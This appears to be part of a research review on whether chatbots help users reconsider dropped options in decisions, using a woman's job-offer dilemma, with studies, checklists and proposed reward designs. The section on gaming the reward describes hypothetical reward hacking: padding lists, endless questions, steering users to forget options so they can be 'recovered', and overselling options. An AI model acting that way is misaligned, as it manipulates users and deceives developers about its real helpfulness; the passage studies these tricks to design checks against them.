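| Who chose | Human-written: compromise | Human-written: reframing | GPT-5-written: compromise | GPT-5-written: reframing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34.8% | 25.6% | 37.8% | 24.5% |
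| Models, on average | 25.9% | 15.0% | 52.1% | 29.9% |

People chose one of the added options about equally often whichever author had written them (60.4% and 62.2%), but models chose one twice as often when GPT-5 had written them (82.0% against 41.0%). The gap was almost as large for the other models, so GPT-5's preference for its own writing can't fully explain it. The two authors had worked on different dilemmas, which may account for some of the gap.

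People choosing at random would pick one of the two added options 50% of the time, so the preference for them was modest. That preference came entirely from the compromises, since people chose reframings about as often as expected by chance. Users may therefore be more willing to accept a compromise, such as a later start, than a new question.

The researchers also had models and people write alternatives for the same dilemmas. In head-to-head comparisons judged by people, GPT-5's reframings won 67.7% of the time and human-written ones 23.7%. Evaluators using a checklist gave GPT-5 90 out of 100 for changing the structure of the dilemma and gave the human writers 60. Claude Sonnet 4.5's reframings had a higher win rate on feasibility than GPT-5's (59.3% against 43.8%), so the most striking reframing may not be the most practical.

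Models can therefore produce a new framing when asked. But the instructions in this study defined a reframing and ruled out compromises, which is far more guidance than a chatbot gets forty messages into a conversation. The framings also only had to differ from the two options given, so a user may already have considered them.

The wording of the instructions also affected the models' choices. In a follow-up test, all 12 models chose the added options less often under neutral instructions than under instructions that mentioned feasibility and resolving the conflict. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share fell from 66% to 53%. Anyone testing a prompt for reopening decisions should therefore try several wordings. They should also have people judge the results, because model judges could badly overestimate how attractive a model's alternatives are.

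### Two ways to reopen Ruth's decision

Suppose Ruth has just agreed to let the chatbot draw up a table of the pros and cons of accepting and declining. A weak intervention would be to ask, "Have you considered other options?" She could truthfully answer yes, because she considered five on the first evening. The question doesn't specify what is missing or why it might matter.

A stronger reply would use what she has already written:

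> "We've been treating the offer as something you accept or decline as it stands, but you haven't said the start date is fixed. You mentioned July would be much easier because of your son's exams. When I draw up the table, should I include asking for a July start, or have you ruled that out?"

This reply names an assumption and an option that disappeared without a reason, and it gives her an easy way to say no. A researcher could score both replies with a checklist, using Choi and colleagues' scale of 1 for yes, 0.5 for partly and 0 for no.

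| Check | Weak reply | Strong reply |
|---|---|---|
| Looks beyond accepting or declining | 0.5 | 1 |
| Names an unexamined assumption | 0 | 1 |
| Names an option that Ruth dropped | 0 | 1 |
| Offers something she could realistically do | 0 | 0.5 |
| Makes it easy to say she has ruled it out | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 4.5 |

The strong reply gets only half a point for realism because nobody knows whether the hospital will agree. The two replies might get the same score for framing acceptance, since both question the yes-or-no choice.

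Ruth's reply matters more than the checklist. If she answers the weak question with "No, I think that's it", a coder marks it as ignored and she still has two live options. If she answers the strong one with "Yes, I'd forgotten, how should I ask?", the later start is live again and she has begun to weigh it. In a made-up example, her attention might shift from 70% on accepting and 30% on declining to 50% on accepting, 20% on declining and 30% on the later start, which would raise her effective number of options from 1.8 to 2.8.

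She might also reply that the hospital needs someone by April. She would still have only two options, but she would now have a reason for the shorter list. That is also a good result, but a study that counted only recovered options would record it as a failure. Researchers should report both how many faded options people recover and how many they now reject for a reason.

Nobody appears to have compared these two replies in real decisions. The closest evidence is Bond and colleagues' finding that a warning works better than a plain request to look again. Reflecti-Mate steered people towards neglected kinds of thought, but it didn't name dropped options. A trial could randomly assign people who ask for a table to one of three groups: one would get the table at once, one would get the weak question first, and one would get the strong question first. A fourth group could be asked about a plausible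 option they had never mentioned, to test whether reminding people of their own ideas works better than adding new ones. Everyone would list their options again four days later.

### Is it worth interrupting?

Reopening a decision takes effort, and Ruth only asked for a table. In the experiment on car features, people found answering questions much more demanding than having the model rewrite their idea, by 0.86 standard deviations. Most of the difference was because rewriting took less effort than working without AI. Answering questions was only slightly more demanding than working without AI (60 against 57 on a 100-point scale).

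In BIT's trial, 94% of people without AI finished the survey, compared with 70% of those who had to consult the advice-giving chatbot and 65% of those who had to answer its reflective questions. Most of the dropout therefore came with the compulsory chat, though the questions may have added a little. People with a real decision to make might be more patient than survey participants, but a chatbot that interrupts at every turn will still lose some of them.

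Whether one question is worth asking depends on how likely the user is to want the option back. Let *p* be that chance, *g* the gain if she does, and *c* the cost of the interruption. Reopening is worthwhile if

$$p \times g > c$$

Suppose the gain is 10 points and the interruption subtracts 1. If users want back 40% of the options that faded without a reason, asking about one gains 4 points on average. If they want back only 5% of the options they ruled out themselves, asking about one gains 0.5 points on average, which is less than the interruption subtracts. These figures are made up, but researchers could estimate *p* for each kind of loss from the follow-up interviews.

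Reopening can also seem paternalistic. Ruth is an adult who knows her own family, and if a chatbot keeps questioning her choice, it implies that she hasn't thought about it. A question leaves her free to say no, but the chatbot still decides which option to bring back, and that can influence her. Reviving the later start is easier to justify than promoting an option the chatbot prefers, because the later start was her own idea. The chatbot should explain why it is asking and then accept her answer. BIT's reflective chatbot had a similar rule, which let it acknowledge when a user seemed to have reached a decision and ask whether they needed anything else.

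Another objection is that listing weak alternatives creates false balance. A table that gives "commute to Edinburgh every week" the same space as "accept" makes the two look equally serious. Weak options can also change how people see the others, as the magazine decoy did. If the chatbot added "accept and start next Monday" to Ruth's table, the original terms might look generous by comparison, even though the offer hadn't changed.

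A chatbot should leave out any option that is worse than another in every way that matters to the user. For each remaining option, it should say how likely it is to work and what she would need to find out. For example, it can say that asking for July takes one email and that the hospital may refuse. It should be selective with counterarguments too, because three trivial objections to the Edinburgh job could distract her from the serious one about her mother.

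### When to leave a choice closed

Reopening an option is most justified when it faded without a reason or when the user dropped it because of something the chatbot wrote, as Ruth did with working from home. The chatbot should tell her that it doesn't know this hospital's policy and suggest that she ask. New information can also justify reopening an option, for example if the hospital mentions that other recruits have started in the summer.

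A good time to ask about dropped options is just before a step that fixes the set of options, such as drawing up a table or drafting a reply to the hospital. On the first evening, the question may be premature because Ruth is still adding options. After she signs the contract, it may only cause regret, unless she can still change the terms.

Users can ask for this check themselves. Ruth could begin by typing, "Before you compare my options or draft anything, tell me once about any option I mentioned but didn't rule out." This is more specific than telling a chatbot to challenge her, which can produce superficial objections. It also means that she has asked for the interruption.

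A chatbot should defer more to the user when she has ruled out an option deliberately. Ruth won't commute because she would spend nights away from her son, and the chatbot is in no position to correct that reason. It could mention a job-share that would need only one night away, because that fact bears on her reason, but it shouldn't ask whether she is sure she minds being away from him. If she has already considered a July start and decided she would rather leave Leeds before the summer, the chatbot should draw up the two-column table she asked for.

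## Training models to reopen a closed framing

Ruth could ask a chatbot to check for options she has dropped, but most people with a job offer won't know to do that. A developer could instead train the model to ask about the July start without being prompted.

### How training shapes a reply

Developers usually train a chatbot in three stages:

1. **Pre-training:** the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text.
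2. **Fine-tuning on examples:** it learns to imitate good replies to requests.
3. **Preference training:** people or other models compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. In some methods, a second model learns to predict these choices and gives each new reply a score, called a reward, which the chatbot learns to raise. In others, the chatbot learns directly from the pairs.

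Preference training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Let $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ be the chance that the model gives reply *y* to message *x* before this stage, *r* the reward for that reply, and β how hard training pushes towards higher rewards. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the ideal result as

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

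Suppose that when Ruth asks for a table of pros and cons, the model draws it up 70% of the time and first asks about the July start 30% of the time. Raters like the table slightly more, so its reward is 0.5 higher. With β at 1, the question's share falls to 21%. With β at 5, it falls to 3%. (The figures are made up.)

Raters who judge each reply alone may well prefer the table, because it looks finished and the question looks like a delay. The question's benefit appears only when Ruth remembers the July start in her next message. *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (2026), which is about choosing the best model to answer each turn, makes the general point that immediate rewards are short-sighted whenever a reply influences what the user types next.

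### When models start accepting the framing

If preference training were the main reason that chatbots accept a user's framing, models should accept it much less often before that stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each training stage. One test used ELEPHANT's requests for personal advice. The table gives the share of coherent, relevant replies that accepted the framing.

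| Model | Pre-training | Fine-tuning on examples | Preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 90.7% | 91.3% | 94.7% | 95.2% |
| OLMo 3 | 93.9% | 90.1% | 81.6% | 82.1% |
| Tülu 3 | 92.4% | 96.0% | 95.8% | 95.9% |

The models already accepted the framing in more than 90% of these replies after pre-training, before any training with rewards. The same judge found that 63% of human replies accepted it. The pre-training figures are less reliable than the others because more than half of the replies at that stage were incoherent or irrelevant. Counting every reply, the models' rates were 80% to 86%, still well above the human rate.

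Preference training then affected models differently. It lowered OLMo 3's framing acceptance by 8.5 points, while the share of its replies that validated the user's feelings rose from 84% to 89%. A model can therefore become warmer while questioning the user's framing more often. Across the study's three sycophancy benchmarks, preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

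This doesn't rule out preference training as a partial cause of the habit. In all three models, the replies that raters preferred activated an internal signal of sycophancy more strongly than the ones they rejected. But fine-tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training, and those examples activated the signal about as strongly on average. Other models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, so some of the habit may have come from those models' training.

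Yang and colleagues compared stages of training rather than ways of rewarding replies, so their results can't show whether rewarding whole conversations would work better. The results do count against blaming the preference stage alone, so a developer who wants a model to reopen framings should probably also change the example replies it learns from.

### Losing the ability to take another view

A narrow default does less harm if the user can override it. Ruth, for example, could tell the chatbot to put her family first and get different advice. Dierking and colleagues tested whether training weakens this ability. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflected opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained copies of three models to favour one side of each of six such pairs of values, then tested them on new questions, including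 some about work and family, subjects left out of the training.

The models soon chose the trained side on nearly every question. With more training, they also stopped following instructions to take the other side. In most of these failures, they could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. Models could follow these instructions until later in training when they answered in their own words, and some could still argue for the opposing answer after they had stopped picking it.

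A small amount of extra training, only in recognising which answer matched which view, largely repaired the damage in one of the models, Llama 3.1. Its ability to take the requested side rose from near zero to over 90%, and it mostly kept its trained default. The recognition questions closely resembled the test instructions, which may have helped.

By analogy, a chatbot trained mostly on answering questions as asked could become worse at finding a new framing, even when a user asks for one. However, the experiment was about values rather than framings, and its training was deliberately one-sided.

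The same paper proposes setting a target for how often each perspective should appear. The developer chooses a target share *q* for each perspective *s*, and training balances it against the share $p_{\text{reward}}$ that the reward alone would produce:

$$p(s) \propto p_{\text{reward}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\, q(s)^{\alpha}$$

In the earlier example with β at 5, the question about July appeared in 3% of replies. With a target of 50% and α at 0.5, it would appear in about 16%. In two preliminary tests, a practical version of the method moved a model's answers closer to the chosen mix.

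That version checks the mix across many users' prompts. If half the people with job offers got a yes-or-no answer and the other half got a broader question, the mix would be exactly on target, but nobody would have seen both. It could increase the variety of options across users without giving Ruth any more options.

### Helping people discover what they want

*DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to training a model for the kind of help Ruth needs. It starts from the observation that people often can't say what they want until they see possibilities. Someone who asks for an essay in a "unique" tone may be unable to answer "What kind of unique?", but may recognise the right tone after reading one draft that is overly emotional and another that is distant.

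Nobody can observe what real users have yet to discover, so the researchers built simulated ones:

1. A language model lists the specific features of a finished story, article or drawing, and arranges them from general to specific. For example, "includes an animal" leads to "includes a pet", which leads to "includes a cat".
2. The simulated user starts with a few general wishes, which the researchers call intents, and can state only those it has discovered.
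3. If a reply asks about the next wish or shows an example of it, the user discovers that wish and can ask for it. A near miss, such as a dog instead of a cat, can bring the user part of the way.
4. The reply earns one point for every wish the user discovers, minus a penalty for length.

In symbols, with $I_t$ as the set of discovered wishes at turn *t*,

$$R = |I_{t+1}| - |I_t| - \min\bigl(\lambda \max(0,\ \text{length} - \tau),\ 1\bigr)$$

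Length is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For most of training, τ was 250 and λ was 0.001, so a 650-token reply that led to two discoveries earned 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 points. The penalty never exceeded one point, so a very long reply with two discoveries scored higher than a short one with none.

To create training data, two models each wrote a reply at every turn, and the conversation continued from the reply with the higher reward. Kim and colleagues then trained two small open models. One stage taught them to imitate the resulting conversations, and another used the pairs of better and worse replies. A final stage, used only for Qwen3-8B, rewarded new replies as the model wrote them. The table shows Qwen3-8B's scores in five-turn conversations with new simulated users. Each score is the share of wishes the model discovered, excluding wishes that every version or no version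 discovered.

| Version | Creative writing | Technical writing | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.2 | 40.7 | 47.0 |
| Untrained, told to help users discover what they want | 39.0 | 41.3 | 47.0 |
| Imitation only | 34.9 | 41.6 | 48.9 |
| Pairs only | 42.6 | 42.2 | 46.9 |
| Imitation, then pairs | 44.0 | 47.5 | 42.6 |
| Imitation, pairs, then live rewards | 45.2 | 48.2 | 48.7 |

Full training beat prompting by six or seven points in creative and technical writing, but by less than two in drawing. The other model, Llama 3.1, improved in creative writing and drawing but not in technical writing. The gains also appeared when the researchers used a different model to simulate the user.

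Training also changed how the model mixed two kinds of reply in the creative-writing conversations. The researchers labelled a reply divergent if it offered several options or asked questions, and convergent if it developed a single version. In the untrained Qwen model, 91% of three-reply sequences were entirely convergent. After imitation training alone, 43% were entirely divergent. The fully trained version had the most balanced mix and often alternated between the two. Alternating makes sense because working on one option can reveal preferences that a list would not. For example, Ruth might realise how much her son's exams matter only while planning a start in April.

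#### Why discovery differs from reopening

The reward counts requirements, and each new requirement rules out some options. Someone who first asks for a poem about "an animal" and then for one about "a tabby cat" has learned what they want but will accept fewer poems. If Ruth discovered that she needed a July start, a school place and a two-bedroom flat, the reward would rise by three points even though fewer moves would be acceptable to her.

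The simulated users also never drop a wish once they discover it, so the reward can't teach a model to notice when a wish has faded, which is what Ruth needs. The assumption fits writing fairly well, since only four of 75 conversations with real people contained a genuine reversal, but it's a poor fit for decisions because people drop options as they decide.

Each of those 75 people was randomly assigned the untrained model, the prompted one or a trained one, and used it to write a story, poem or personal essay. With the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the prompted one. If the groups were equal in size, the gap between 84% and 80% is one person. People using the trained model also spent less time on the task, though some found its options overwhelming or rather standard. The researchers measured satisfaction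 and time but not the alternatives people had in mind.

### Rewarding good arguments

One could try to make a model question a bad framing by rewarding it for arguing well. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model on 156 moral dilemmas from four classic novels. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt and judged every pair itself. Answers that won more often earned a higher reward.

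The researchers then tested the trained model on moral choices and on everyday disputes from ELEPHANT. They also tested the untrained model with four worked examples in its prompt, either picked at random or chosen to discourage the behaviour in question.

| Measure | Untrained | Untrained, random examples | Untrained, chosen examples | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 4.3% | 2.1% | 6.6% |
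| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 6.2% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 81.4% | 29.0% | 7.5% |
| Accepts the user's framing, by a larger judge | 54.3% | – | – | 58.6% |

The trained model was more decisive and more consistent, but it also accepted the user's framing slightly more often. The much higher rates of 81.4% and 29.0% are for the untrained model with examples, so they don't measure the effect of training. The two judges differed widely on how often the model accepted the framing, but both found an increase, of 2.3 and 4.3 points. The researchers ran each version of the training only once, so another run could give a somewhat different result.

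De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict learns to reach one, and that the easiest premise to start from is the one in the prompt. The training dilemmas may have encouraged this too, because the researchers used a logic program to remove any case in which a person could fulfil both duties. The model therefore never practised finding compromises such as a later start date.

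The model also learned to use words such as "must" and "should" more often, and these words were the feature most strongly associated with reward. A model rewarded by a judge for reopening decisions might similarly learn to write "have you considered" without having anything useful to add.

### Rewarding support for autonomy

Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, tried to reward respect for the user's independence directly. They scored each reply as

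$$U = \text{autonomy} - \text{dependency} - 1.25 \times \text{coercion} + 0.35 \times \text{support}$$

Four small models supplied the ratings. The main system wrote five replies, one of them with settings adjusted to how vulnerable the user seemed, and sent the highest-scoring one. On 200 invented conversations, it averaged 0.41, compared with 0.16 for a model fine-tuned on good replies and 0.34 for one trained on pairs of better and worse replies.

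The 0.25-point gain over fine-tuning therefore came from choosing among replies, whereas training on pairs gained 0.18. The autonomy rating barely moved, from 3.79 to 3.81. About four fifths of the main system's gain came from lower coercion ratings. The same models chose the replies and graded the results, which favours a system built to score well with them. A single human rater preferred the system's replies in 14 of 24 cases.

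Less coercive replies are worthwhile, but they wouldn't necessarily widen the options Ruth considers. A chatbot could gently assure her that the choice between accepting and declining is entirely hers without mentioning any other option.

### What a reward for reopening would need

None of these rewards pays a model for bringing back something the user lost. One that did could take this form:

$$R = \sum_j w_j u_j - a\,m - b\,L - k\,x$$

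The term $u_j$ is 1 if the user weighs a dropped option or framing *j* after the model raises it, and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the importance of *j* to the user, from 0 to 1. The penalties cover *m*, the number of items the model raises and the user doesn't weigh; *L*, the length beyond a set limit; and *x*, the number of deliberate exclusions the model questions without new information.

"Weighs" has the same meaning as in the transcript codes, so the model gets no reward if the user only replies with a polite "good idea." If Ruth rules July out because the hospital needs someone by April, the model still gets the reward. Rewarding it only for options the user keeps would train it to persuade users to keep them.

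Suppose the July start has an importance of 0.8, each ignored item costs 0.1, every 100 words over the limit cost 0.1, and questioning a deliberate exclusion costs 1. The rewards would be:

| Reply | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about July, which Ruth then weighs | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Lists July and nine other ideas, 200 words over the limit; she weighs only July | 0.8 − 0.9 − 0.2 | −0.3 |
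| Asks again about the weekly commute, which she ruled out because of her son | −1 | −1.0 |

Accuracy, as well as courtesy, is a reason to penalize a model for questioning exclusions. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested eight models on multi-turn tasks such as coding and maths. Accuracy fell by 5.6 points when the conversation included a proposed change that the user accepted, and by 8.1 points when the user rejected it. After Ruth turns down a July start, the chatbot might therefore be more likely to put the wrong date in her reply to the hospital. Some recent models largely avoided such errors in coding, so the loss of accuracy may shrink.

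The reward also has to cover more than the next message. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) trains models to ask for missing information. It rewards each question for its immediate gain plus an estimate of its later value, and penalises questions that make no progress. For Ruth, the later value would include what she still wants to consider four days after the chat.

Training takes thousands of conversations, so a developer couldn't wait four days for every reward. The developer could use simulated users instead, provided they can forget options. Each simulated user could start with five options, forget some after several messages without a mention, and rule out others for a private reason. The program would record which options were forgotten and which were ruled out, so it could calculate every term in the reward. Simulated users are often too cooperative, so the developer would have to use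 real people's follow-up answers to set the probability that a simulated user takes up an option.

### How a model could game the reward

This kind of training reinforces whatever earns points, including behavior the developer didn't intend. Padding is the easiest example to foresee. If the penalty for ignored items is too small, the model can earn points by listing ten token alternatives, since the user might pick one. Two measures would reveal padding: the share of raised items that the user weighs, and the effective number of options four days later, calculated from the attention the user gives each one.

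Questions bring a different risk, because a model that can earn credit for each one may keep asking as the user's deadline approaches. *Ask or Answer* (2026), which covers replies to health misinformation, penalizes each question more heavily as the conversation goes on. A study could also report how many users decide by their deadline and how many turns they need. It should compare these results with those of people using an ordinary chatbot, since a user who takes an extra day to ask about July may have used the time well.

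A model rewarded for recovering dropped options could cause users to drop them in the first place. It could steer the conversation towards rents for ten messages, then bring back the July start. It would earn credit for each recovery, but Ruth would be no better off than if the option had never faded. Subtracting a point for each option that fades without a reason would remove most of this incentive. Comparing users' final options with those of people who thought alone would show whether any benefit remained.

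Other tricks need other checks:

| Trick | What would catch it |
|---|---|
| Offering five versions of accepting the job | Coverage of different categories of option |
| Overselling an option so that the user agrees to consider it | Whether the user still wants it four days later, after a reminder of either the original question or a broader one |
| Adding words such as "however" without challenging anything | A coder who has to name the assumption that the reply questions |
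| Replacing the user's problem with a more dramatic one | A check that the new framing rests on something the user wrote |
| Learning what pleases the simulated user | A trial with real people |

Researchers have already had to guard against some of these. Isley and colleagues instructed their framing judge not to count "but" or "however" alone as a challenge. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), which trains models to imitate people in conversation, tells its judge to watch for stock phrases such as "the real issue is" and penalises replies that turn the discussion into a different dispute.

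No single score catches every way a model can game it, so the developer should keep some measures out of the reward. A model can't learn to exploit the four-day follow-up directly if it is never trained on those answers. But the follow-up will gradually become a less reliable check if the developer repeatedly picks the version that does best on it.

### What the evidence supports so far

Training can change how a model handles a framing. Preference training made OLMo 3 accept users' framings less often, and Kim and colleagues' training made models alternate between offering options and developing one of them. Training can also make a model handle framings worse, as rewarding good arguments did.

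There is little evidence that such changes last through a long conversation. The models in *DISCOVERLLM* kept their overall lead through five turns with simulated users. Real users sent at least eight messages and rated the trained model higher from the third turn onwards, but ratings don't show whether it kept offering alternatives. Ruth's chat was about forty messages long, and by then a trained model might, like any other, have stopped offering options beyond her yes-or-no question.

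None of the studies here tested whether training widens the set of options people seriously consider. A trial could give people with real job offers either a trained model or the same model before that training, then ask everyone to list their options four days later.
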